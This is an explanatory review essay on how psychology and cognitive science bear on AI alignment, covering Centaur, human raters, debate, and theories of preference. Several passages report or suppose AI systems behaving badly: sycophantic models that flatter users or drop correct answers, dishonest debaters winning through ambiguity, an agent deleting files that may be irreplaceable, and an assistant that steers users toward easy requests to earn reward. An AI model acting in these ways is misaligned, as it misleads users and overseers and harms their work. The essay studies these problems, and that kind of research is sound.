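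Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a game called the horizon task, it won about as many points as people did (an average of 54.1 versus 52.8) and explored uncertain options about as much. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect the game was designed to show, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn. Players can play differently and still earn similar average scores, so the result about points doesn't conflict with this finding. The two teams' findings about exploration are harder to reconcile, and the teams measured exploration in different ways.

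*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur still beat those models when the researchers removed the task and left only the choices. On some other tasks, it did worse than the models when the researchers removed the choices.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a more drastic version of this test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four after the researchers deleted the instructions, and on two when they left only the sequence of choices. They then replaced the instructions with one to answer J every time, regardless of the rest of the text. Centaur mostly did not answer J, and it again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.

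They conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions, which goes a bit far. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do next, and a participant who has been choosing freely for dozens of rounds is plainly not following an order to answer J. A sensible human forecaster would ignore the order too. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the proper instructions than without them, so it made some use of them. The safer conclusion is that a person's earlier choices are so informative that a model can score well while making little use of what the person is trying to do.

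Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur has human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that the model could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that Bowers got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. The digit result is more telling because Centaur's training data included tests of how many digits people can remember. It had learned to predict people's answers in those tests without acquiring the memory limit that produced them.

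### Does prediction explain anything?

Many cognitive scientists would not have been satisfied even if Centaur had passed all these tests. Bowers and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that their field's main goal is explanation, and that a successful prediction is not an explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue more precisely in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict such people as easily as real ones. Its success in predicting real people therefore doesn't show why they behave as they do.

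Orr and colleagues add that the network has about 7,000 times as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as there are choices in the data. This ratio exaggerates the problem, since tuning left nearly all the parameters unchanged. The added connections number roughly 105 million, still about ten for every choice.

Binz has largely accepted the objection about explanation. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether the model pointed to a new theory of the mind, he answered that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He sees it as a benchmark for how much of people's behaviour a good theory should be able to predict.

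A case study in the Centaur paper shows how this could work. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another language model to describe the participants' strategy in words. According to its description, people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A formula based on this description fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not nearly as well as Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).

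The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people were weighing the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability, rather than using reliability only to break ties. A formula that did the same scored 71.7, about level with Centaur, and anyone can read it. Centaur's predictions showed how much there was to explain, and a short psychological theory then explained it. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that Centaur can help researchers improve theories of the mind as well as compete with them.

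### What language models expect people to do

An ordinary chatbot has no special training on psychology experiments, but its training data includes an enormous amount of text about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what five such models had learned about human choice. They asked the models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

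They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value in money. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| | With the expected-value rule | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
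| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The best models of the time predicted that people would almost always choose the option with the higher average payoff, but people did so less consistently. Given a choice between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10, many people would take the $4, but such a model would predict that nearly everyone would gamble, because the gamble is worth $5 on average. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys rather than people.

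Without step-by-step reasoning, the models no longer predicted that people would choose by calculation, but their predictions were no more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices, and in some problems they seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

The word "rational" in the paper's title needs a caveat, because the rule measures outcomes in dollars, not utility. A person who dislikes risk can take the $4 without making a mistake. The models got people's choices wrong, whether or not those choices were irrational.

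Liu and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, showing the models which set of objects someone had chosen and asking them to infer what the person liked. On 47 such problems, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. The explanation is that people also overestimate how rational others are, and the model had learned to interpret people with the same error.

All five models are from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. The later evidence is about how models make their own choices, not how well they predict people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models the experiments that economists use to document human biases. As the models became larger and more advanced, their preferences looked more human, but their beliefs were often rational where people's are biased.

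### Training an assistant makes it less like a person

The way assistants are made may explain these results. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then post-train it to follow instructions, reason its way to correct answers or handle images. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

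In nearly every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the version with further training. Models trained to follow instructions did worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, reasoning models by 0.14 and models trained on images by 0.07. These effects are small, but across four generations of the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.04, then 0.13 and 0.16. The base models kept getting better at predicting people.

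Post-trained models picked people's most common response less often than base models did. The loss therefore can't be due only to post-training making a model's answers less varied, and so less like people's erratic ones. The loss was largest for experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

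The result covers three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), not the leading commercial assistants, whose base models outsiders can't test. It also measures whether a model responds as people do, which is different from whether it can predict how people respond. A good doctor doesn't share her patients' misconceptions about antibiotics but can predict them well. An assistant might answer a puzzle correctly and still predict which wrong answer most people give. Liu and colleagues tested this ability directly and found it poor, but they used older models.

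Post-training does not have to cause this effect. Centaur was made by giving an existing model extra training, and it predicted people's behavior better than that model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. A developer could keep one model for predicting people and another for helping them.

### What a predictor leaves out

An implicit model of people, learned from text and choices, can already predict what people will do next in familiar kinds of situation, which is one of the jobs cognitive models were meant to do. It usually predicts at least as well as the specialists' formulas, with far less work. For this kind of prediction, Sutton's lesson seems to hold for psychology too.

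Russell needs a cognitive model for a different purpose, inferring people's preferences from their actions. In his formula, the cognitive model supplies the probability of an action given what the person wants. Centaur supplies the probability of an action given the situation and the person's earlier actions, with no term for what the person wants. Even a perfect predictor would leave Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved. It couldn't help us choose between the two accounts of the cake eater, since both predict the same choices.

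Text might supply the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said observation alone can't. People who eat cake also write about it, complaining that they had no willpower, asking friends to hide the biscuits, and telling each other which choices were mistakes. A network trained on millions of such remarks can learn these assumptions, namely which wants people usually stand by and which they regret. This is probably the best argument that machines can do without an explicit theory of the mind, and the correlation of 0.97 with human judges is some evidence for it. For everyday requests, a machine that understands people as well as other people do may be good enough.

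But other people's judgments are the wrong standard when people misread each other in the same way. If onlookers assume that everyone does what is best for them, a machine that agrees with the onlookers will make the same mistake and bring the cake. Correcting an error that nearly everyone makes takes evidence from outside everyday opinion, which comes mainly from psychologists' experiments. That evidence could go into the training data, as it did for Centaur, instead of into a formula inside the machine.

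A machine that serves one person also needs information about how that person differs from the average. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The studies of Centaur suggest that a person's own past choices are far more useful. An assistant will have many of these for a long-time user but very few for a new one.

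A record of past choices is least reliable when circumstances change, and an assistant's actions constantly change them. Suppose the assistant is considering moving the cake out of sight. A model that relies on her record would still predict that she chooses cake 80% of the time. The explicit model with a temptation term predicts 35%, because it represents temptation as the reason for her choice, and moving the cake would remove that temptation. A large language model may also get this right, because its training data includes plenty of advice about hiding snacks. Researchers could test this by using both kinds of model to predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried yet, then trying those changes on people.

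## What do psychologists and cognitive scientists now contribute to alignment?

Psychologists routinely run experiments of that kind, but they have had little say in how companies build the most capable systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, their proposal for a workshop at CogSci 2026, the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, that cognitive science has had "a limited role in shaping how frontier AI systems are developed and deployed". They find this surprising, since cognitive scientists have studied the relevant questions for decades.

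Two of the five organisers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute has made cognitive science one of the research areas of the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million. Much of the work it wants to fund concerns the people whose judgements developers use to train and check AI systems.

### People as judges

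In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, written before today's chatbots, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for studying those people. They considered a simple plan for alignment: ask people many questions about their preferences, train a model on the answers, and have the AI system do well according to that model. If people always answered reliably, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't think for long about each question. Irving and Askell wanted the answers people would give without these limits, and argued that researchers could learn how to get closer to those answers only by experimenting on people.

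They concentrated on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She can judge this exchange without having known about the express service. They hoped that the most convincing argument would usually be the true one, which would let a person supervise a system that knows more than she does.

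Irving and Askell expected debate between AI systems to correct a good judge's errors and amplify a bad judge's, and they didn't know which kind of judge most people are. AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play both debaters and the judge. They had already tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, and the judge could look at only one pixel per debater. The honest debater usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, a lay judge sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice.

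According to the AI Security Institute's research agenda, later studies at OpenAI in 2020 showed that dishonest debaters could also win by using ambiguous language, or by making long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but more recent experiments with human debaters have not used it, according to the agenda. A newer version of debate, meant to deal with the hidden flaws, had been analyzed mathematically but not tested on people.

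### Five bottlenecks

Irving also co-wrote a broader paper from the institute, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026). It points out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing a deployed system, and calls for research on five bottlenecks in human supervision.

Research in psychology suggests that people's ratings of AI answers may be biased and depend on context. Psychologists have long known that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, so a rater's choice between two answers may depend on what else is on the screen. People also judge experts partly by how confident they sound, and may judge chatbots the same way.

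People also disagree about values. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands over money and another decides how much to give back. One community may think the second player should return at least half, and another may disagree. If a developer averages ratings from both, the resulting system may suit neither.

Limited attention is a problem for anyone who has to catch rare failures. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and an auditor checks 500 a day, she will see a harmful one about every two days, after hundreds that were fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if developers train on ratings from people whose judgement has suffered in ways like this, they will reward the conditions that make oversight fail.

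Limited counterfactual reasoning is difficulty judging what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI agent deletes some old files to free disk space and then finishes its task. The result looks fine, but to rate the decision properly, a person has to imagine that one of those files was the only copy.

The last bottleneck is that raters' expertise limits what they can verify. A rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research has the same problem, because a reviewer's approval of research done by AI agents doesn't show that its conclusions are correct.

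The institute's agenda lists possible remedies, mostly as questions. Researchers could give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss their answers, pool many raters' judgements, or offer raters help from an AI system, which they might ignore or follow uncritically. If 101 raters make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Pooling therefore reduces random mistakes but reinforces a bias that most raters share, and shared biases are the kind psychologists have documented best.

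### How a rater's bias could reach a model

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the most studied case. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views, and concluded that human ratings were probably part of the cause.

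Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias like this could get from the ratings into the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training on ratings the model would agree with her 30% of the time. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that the reward model gives every agreeing answer one score and every correcting answer another. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which raters choose agreement over correction, then

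new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^k

The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting, and *k* measures how hard the developer optimises for the reward.

| Raters choose agreement | Model agrees before training | After light optimisation (k = 1) | After heavy optimisation (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 30% | 26% | 14% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 30% | 30% |
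| 55% of the time | 30% | 34% | 54% |

Training a model on the judgements of raters who only slightly prefer agreement can thus make it endorse a false belief more often than not. If the raters slightly prefer correction, the same training makes the model more honest. The effect is small when the model already almost always corrected the user, because there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions with known answers and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or dispute the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

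Next they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward tended to be higher for agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has. It doesn't show where the bias came from, because the experiment started with finished reward models and involved no raters.

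### Are the raters to blame?

Three studies from late 2026 suggest that the raters are a smaller part of the problem than most researchers had assumed.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer went along with the user in 41,783 examples from three public collections of preference ratings. In one collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two collections were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and ties were the most common result in all three.

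Some of that preference is reasonable, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The preference is worrying when the user is wrong, and the collections differ in those cases. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in a collection of votes by ordinary chatbot users and −2.3 points in one from annotators in five countries. So raters do not all share the same bias towards flattery, and a developer can change the signal by choosing different raters or giving them different instructions.

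Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from every stage. These are the averages for the three models:

| | Base model | After instruction tuning | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
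| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, affected sycophancy far more than training on preferences did. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest single rise after instruction tuning came after the preference stage, in training that rewards answers a program can check, when one model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

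These results suggest that the mechanism Shapira and colleagues described added little in these three models, though they don't contradict it. Human judgement still plays a part, because somebody selects the example answers. Yang and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers' choice of data than on users' preferences.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that sycophancy covers at least two behaviours with different origins. Base models already shift towards an answer suggested in the question, and a professor's suggestion moves them more than an unreliable person's. Giving up an answer when the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" mostly appears after further training. This seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where base models gave way most often, but the tests differ.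 Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, some with tailored justifications and citations, and a model may resist a bare objection but yield to an apparent source.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose grading rules stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows what can happen more than what usually happens. Giving an assistant a profile of the user just before the user's question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models. Better raters wouldn't fix that, because it happens after training.

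### Assistants designed from theories of the mind

Other researchers start from an account of how people think and design an assistant around it. Most of this work is still at the proposal stage.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start from contractualism, the theory in moral philosophy that a decision is right if the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. Finding out what everyone would agree to takes a lot of time and resources, even for an advanced machine. Levine and colleagues therefore apply the idea of resource rationality and propose that AI systems use shortcuts to approximate the agreement, making more effort where more accuracy is needed.

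An assistant that books meeting rooms for an office could handle ordinary requests by "first come, first served", a rule that nearly everyone accepts. If a nursing mother needs the only private room, the assistant might work out what her colleagues would say if asked. If the company wants to turn that room into storage, it could actually ask them. The hard part is recognising when the simple rule is no longer good enough. The paper's abstract offers a framework but reports no tests of it. Griffiths's work on human limits also suggests that a machine that can consult a thousand people in a minute may need different shortcuts from the ones people have developed for themselves.

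In *Building machines that learn and think with people*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want to replace tools with "thought partners". A thought partner should understand the user, be understandable to her, and have enough knowledge of the world in common with her for them to work together. For instance, a good programming partner would not only suggest the next line of code but also work out what the programmer is trying to build and what she doesn't know.

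Their method is to give the machine explicit models of the user and the world. The model of the user would contain her goals, beliefs (including false ones) and limits of memory and attention, and the machine would revise it by the rules of probability as it learned about her. Psychologists have tested many of the ingredients, and models of this type have matched the way people learn words, judge physical scenes and guess what others want. It is less certain that engineers need to build these models by hand. Collins and colleagues thought that properties left to emerge from training on huge amounts of data could be brittle. Yet the assistant that helped people build houses in Minecraft, described earlier, did well with a model of the player that its designers had not taken from psychology.

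*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often turn to AI before they know what they want. This is a problem for an assistant that models a user's goals, because it assumes she already has some. Someone might ask for an essay on housing policy before deciding what she thinks about it. An assistant that treats her request as complete will pick a position and argue for it well, and she may adopt that position because the essay is already written. She got what she asked for and may be pleased with it, so her rating wouldn't reveal the problem.

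Jo and colleagues call these exchanges "Fantasia interactions" and argue that the assistant should help people form their intentions over time. The objection also applies to assistance games, because the machine's questions may shape the answers of a person who is still forming her preferences. Jo and colleagues draw on decades of behavioural research to describe the problem, but for a solution they offer a research agenda that includes ways to evaluate such assistants.

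### Should a machine reason as its user does?

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), the team behind the kidney-allocation models, take a stronger position in their position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*. They argue that many people prefer AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information and can report its reasoning truthfully, particularly when the stakes are high. In such cases, they add, some people and organisations may be willing to trust only this kind of AI to act for them.

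They asked 150 Americans to compare three imaginary systems. One couldn't explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". They told participants to assume all three were equally accurate. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system.

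That is a very low bar, and people's choices in particular areas are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in only 5 of 16 areas, among them moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to care when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling a meeting. When asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter said it was very desirable.

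A psychologist would also worry that some participants may have chosen the nicer description, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. A fairer test would describe both systems as careful and well informed and vary only how they reason.

Keswani and colleagues respond to several opposing views. They argue that neural networks don't work with the same abstractions as human reasoning, in reply to the suggestion that these networks already resemble the brain. Others say that trust should depend on how well a system performs, regardless of how it reaches its decisions. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy matters a great deal and that many uses don't need human-like reasoning, but they think some people may refuse to hand over certain decisions to a system that lacks it.

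The most serious objection is that human-like reasoning would reduce accuracy. They answer that it doesn't have to, in principle, and cite the kidney study, where a model of people's shortcuts predicted their choices about as well as standard methods did. That is a fair reply if accuracy means predicting what a particular person would decide, but it doesn't help with a task like diagnosing cancer, where there is a right answer and the best method may be one that no doctor uses. The survey can't settle this either, because it held accuracy equal. To learn how much people value human-like reasoning, researchers would have to ask them how many extra errors they would accept to get it.

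Critics also say that modelling one person's reasoning takes too much data. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people to explain their choices. But explanations and choices can conflict, as in their example of a hiring manager who says he values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They would show him the conflict and let him decide whether to change the model or his decisions. This is a sensible way to handle the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the person himself says which part of his behaviour is the mistake, but it relies on his honesty.

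### Machines as experimental subjects

Psychologists have spent a century inferring mental processes they can't observe directly, and some now use the same methods on AI systems. In the talk *Mapping The Jagged Edges Of AI With The Tools Of Cognitive Science*, Griffiths describes two ways to predict where a system that excels at some tasks will fail at others. Researchers can reason from general properties of neural networks to the weaknesses these should cause, or they can use the known limits of human minds as a guide to which problems are hard.

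His group's best-known result, which Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues published as *Embers of Autoregression* in 2023, came from reasoning about how language models learn. Because developers train a language model to predict the next word, it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it letter by letter, whatever the message says.

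GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one, apparently because it relied partly on how likely a message was. The research method is close to Anderson's rational analysis, but applied to a language model instead of human memory. OpenAI's o1, a later model that reasons step by step, did much better on the same tasks, but it still did better on likely text than on unlikely text.

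The cipher result concerns competence, since a model that garbles a message isn't pursuing the wrong aim. But developers can apply the same reasoning to aims by asking what behaviour their training rewards before they look for it in the finished model. Griffiths's group has begun to study questions closer to alignment. Its CogSci 2026 work listed by Princeton University (2026) includes a method for steering language models' attitudes to risk and an analysis of how sycophantic AI affects its users.

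## Should artificial intelligence be defined in some other way?

Most alignment researchers who draw on psychology still picture a person with preferences and a machine that tries to satisfy them. Some critics object to that picture, or to the underlying idea that intelligence means doing well at an objective. Their alternatives have little in common, and some conflict with each other.

### The case against preferences

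*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest attack on preferences. It separates several claims that researchers often accept together: people roughly maximise a utility function, rational machines should do so too, and a machine is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

They argue that the Boltzmann-rational model leaves out people's systematic mistakes, and that resource rationality would be a better starting point for describing them. But they also doubt that people have complete preferences to infer. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy where she may fall into severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not value them equally. If she did, an extra $100 in the secure country would make her prefer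 it, and it probably wouldn't. A single utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Even when people have preferences, they construct them from reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates each option by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. If a machine learns only that someone chose a short comedy over a long drama, it can't tell whether to recommend a long comedy next.

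Defenders of expected utility usually reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences is open to exploitation. Suppose the woman has a place in the secure country with the $100 bonus. She swaps it for the democracy, because she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps the democracy for the secure country without the bonus, for the same reason, so she has lost $100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work in decision theory that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. She turned down the place with the bonus, so she refuses the last swap. The rule protects her from losing money even though she has no utility function.

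The rule works, but it makes her act as if she now preferred the democracy to the secure country. A defender could say that an agent that follows the rule for long enough will fill in the gaps in its preferences and end up looking much like a maximiser. Whether that happens depends on which choices the agent faces.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think gaps in a machine's preferences could make it safer. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points for an easy request and 4 for a hard one. If it tries to maximize its lifetime total, it has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. They suggest giving it preferences about how well it handles any given sequence of requests, but none between different sequences. It would then do its best on a hard request and have no reason to avoid one. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale, and that Russell's approach of making the machine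 uncertain about its objective might also prevent the problem.

They argue against aligning AI with preferences because preferences change, depend on other people, and can adapt to addiction or oppression. They would instead align each system with the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable lives is better, puts a person's values ahead of a momentary request, and refuses to harm others. They point out that developers already do something like this by asking raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would enjoy.

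For a machine that serves many people, the usual proposal is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utilities if everyone involved maximises expected utility, they share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever all of them prefer. He had to argue separately for equal weights, which require a common scale because multiplying one person's utilities by ten gives her ten times the influence without changing her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate rules for each kind of system. Copyright holders, for example, could veto a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories even if most users would enjoy it.

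The best reply is that a machine would still have to make inferences about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, which is the same inference problem that Russell's robot faces. They also say that where people haven't agreed on a rule, a machine could follow the one they would have agreed on, but predicting that rule requires a good model of people. A defender of the rational-action definition could add that a utility function over whole histories can include promises, roles and rules. That is true, but such a flexible function can fit any behaviour, including doing nothing, so an engineer learns very little from knowing that a machine has one.

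### Can intelligence be separated from the rest of a person?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether a highly intelligent machine could have just any objective in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Russell has imagined a climate-control system that is ordered to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate the human population. Mitchell thinks such stories assume a system that can outwit humanity but lacks basic common sense.

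Mitchell bases her doubt on research into embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on the body. Neuroscientists have found extensive links between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control movement and the senses. Linguists have found that people talk about abstract things in physical terms, which suggests that they also think about them that way. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" could exist apart from them.

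Evidence about people covers only some of what the rational-agent definition was meant to include. A bird's wings supply both lift and thrust, but most aeroplanes use separate parts for each. Russell's climate system could understand what people meant and still pursue its objective in a way they didn't intend, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what a law was for and still look for a loophole.

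Machines can now do most of the things Mitchell cited as beyond them, and systems without bodies have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These systems are an imperfect test of her argument, because they learned from text by people who had bodies and emotions. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that training a model on examples of insecure computer code can make it misbehave in many different settings. This gives Mitchell some support because it suggests that skills and aims are closely connected in these systems. It also supports Russell, because the result is a capable system with worse aims.

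### Communities and teams

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, objects that all four approaches in Russell and Norvig's grid describe an individual that reasons. She grants that the assumption of rationality is simple, applies to many situations, and produces falsifiable predictions. But it works best when a system has all the information it needs, and it leaves out how the system's actions change its setting.

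Dignum would add "change" to thought and action as something that AI produces, and collective reasoning to the human and rational standards. Advice can be right for each person but fail when many people follow it. If a navigation app recommends a side street to 1,000 drivers because it is ten minutes faster than the main road, together they will block it. For collective reasoning, Dignum draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people's identity lies in their connections with others, and on feminist work about who holds power over a technology. Alison Adam, whose 1995 article she cites, wanted to ask whether people are prepared to accept and use AI systems, rather than what intelligence consists of.

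The rational-agent definition can handle the traffic jam. If the objective is to minimize the average journey time of all drivers, the best program spreads them between the two roads. It is harder to write an objective for Dignum's deeper concerns, such as whether a system strengthens a community or who decides what the system is for, and she doesn't explain how to measure them. A machine that promotes harmony might also side with the majority against a dissenter, although she notes that Ubuntu requires a community to hear all its members.

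In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) want machines that make up for human weaknesses. They think copying human psychology would be immoral, because a machine with a mind like ours could suffer, and curiosity is as bad a reason to create one as boredom is to have a child. They would judge a machine by how well it and its user perform together. One machine might answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly and give no sign of which ten are wrong. Another might answer 85, all correctly, and ask for help with the other 15, of which its user solves 12. The second machine gets fewer answers right alone, but 97 with its user's help.

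Russell and Norvig also see no need to copy people, and a designer could make the team's score the objective. The practical difference is that Dietrich and colleagues argue a good team player needs a theory of its colleagues' minds, including their strengths and weaknesses, which makes psychology part of the engineering from the start.

### The case against reunion on present terms

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, care about the link between AI and psychology, but they think the current attempt to restore it will do damage. They wrote the closing article of a journal issue on what the two fields can offer each other. Another contributor, Judith Fan, presents generative AI as a powerful tool for studying how people create drawings and stories, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer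 Each Other?* Van Rooij and Guest warn in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that many of their contemporaries want to combine "the worst of these two worlds".

In psychology, they mean weak theories and a habit of running experiments to find effects instead of explaining abilities. In AI, they mean a habit of mistaking a product for a theory of the mind, or even for a mind. A psychologist who replaces human participants with a chatbot combines the two, because she still looks for effects, but in a chatbot instead of the people she wanted to study.

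*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* agrees with Centaur's critics that prediction isn't explanation, but van Rooij and Guest have further reasons for refusing to treat a trained network as a theory. They argue that a correlation between a network's internal activity and brain activity doesn't show that the network works like a brain, as some researchers claim it does. Parts of a digital clock correlate with parts of a clock with hands, because both keep time, but the two work in completely different ways. Van Rooij and Guest also distinguish tasks from capacities. Predicting how people behave in a laboratory task is far from explaining their capacity to reason about almost anything.

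Their most contentious claim is that engineers can't produce human-level thinking by training machines on human data, because the problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow out of all proportion to its size. For example, a method that has to check every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts would have to check more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. They base this claim on a proof they published with colleagues in 2024, and they conclude that any system engineers build in the near future will be a decoy that only looks like a mind.

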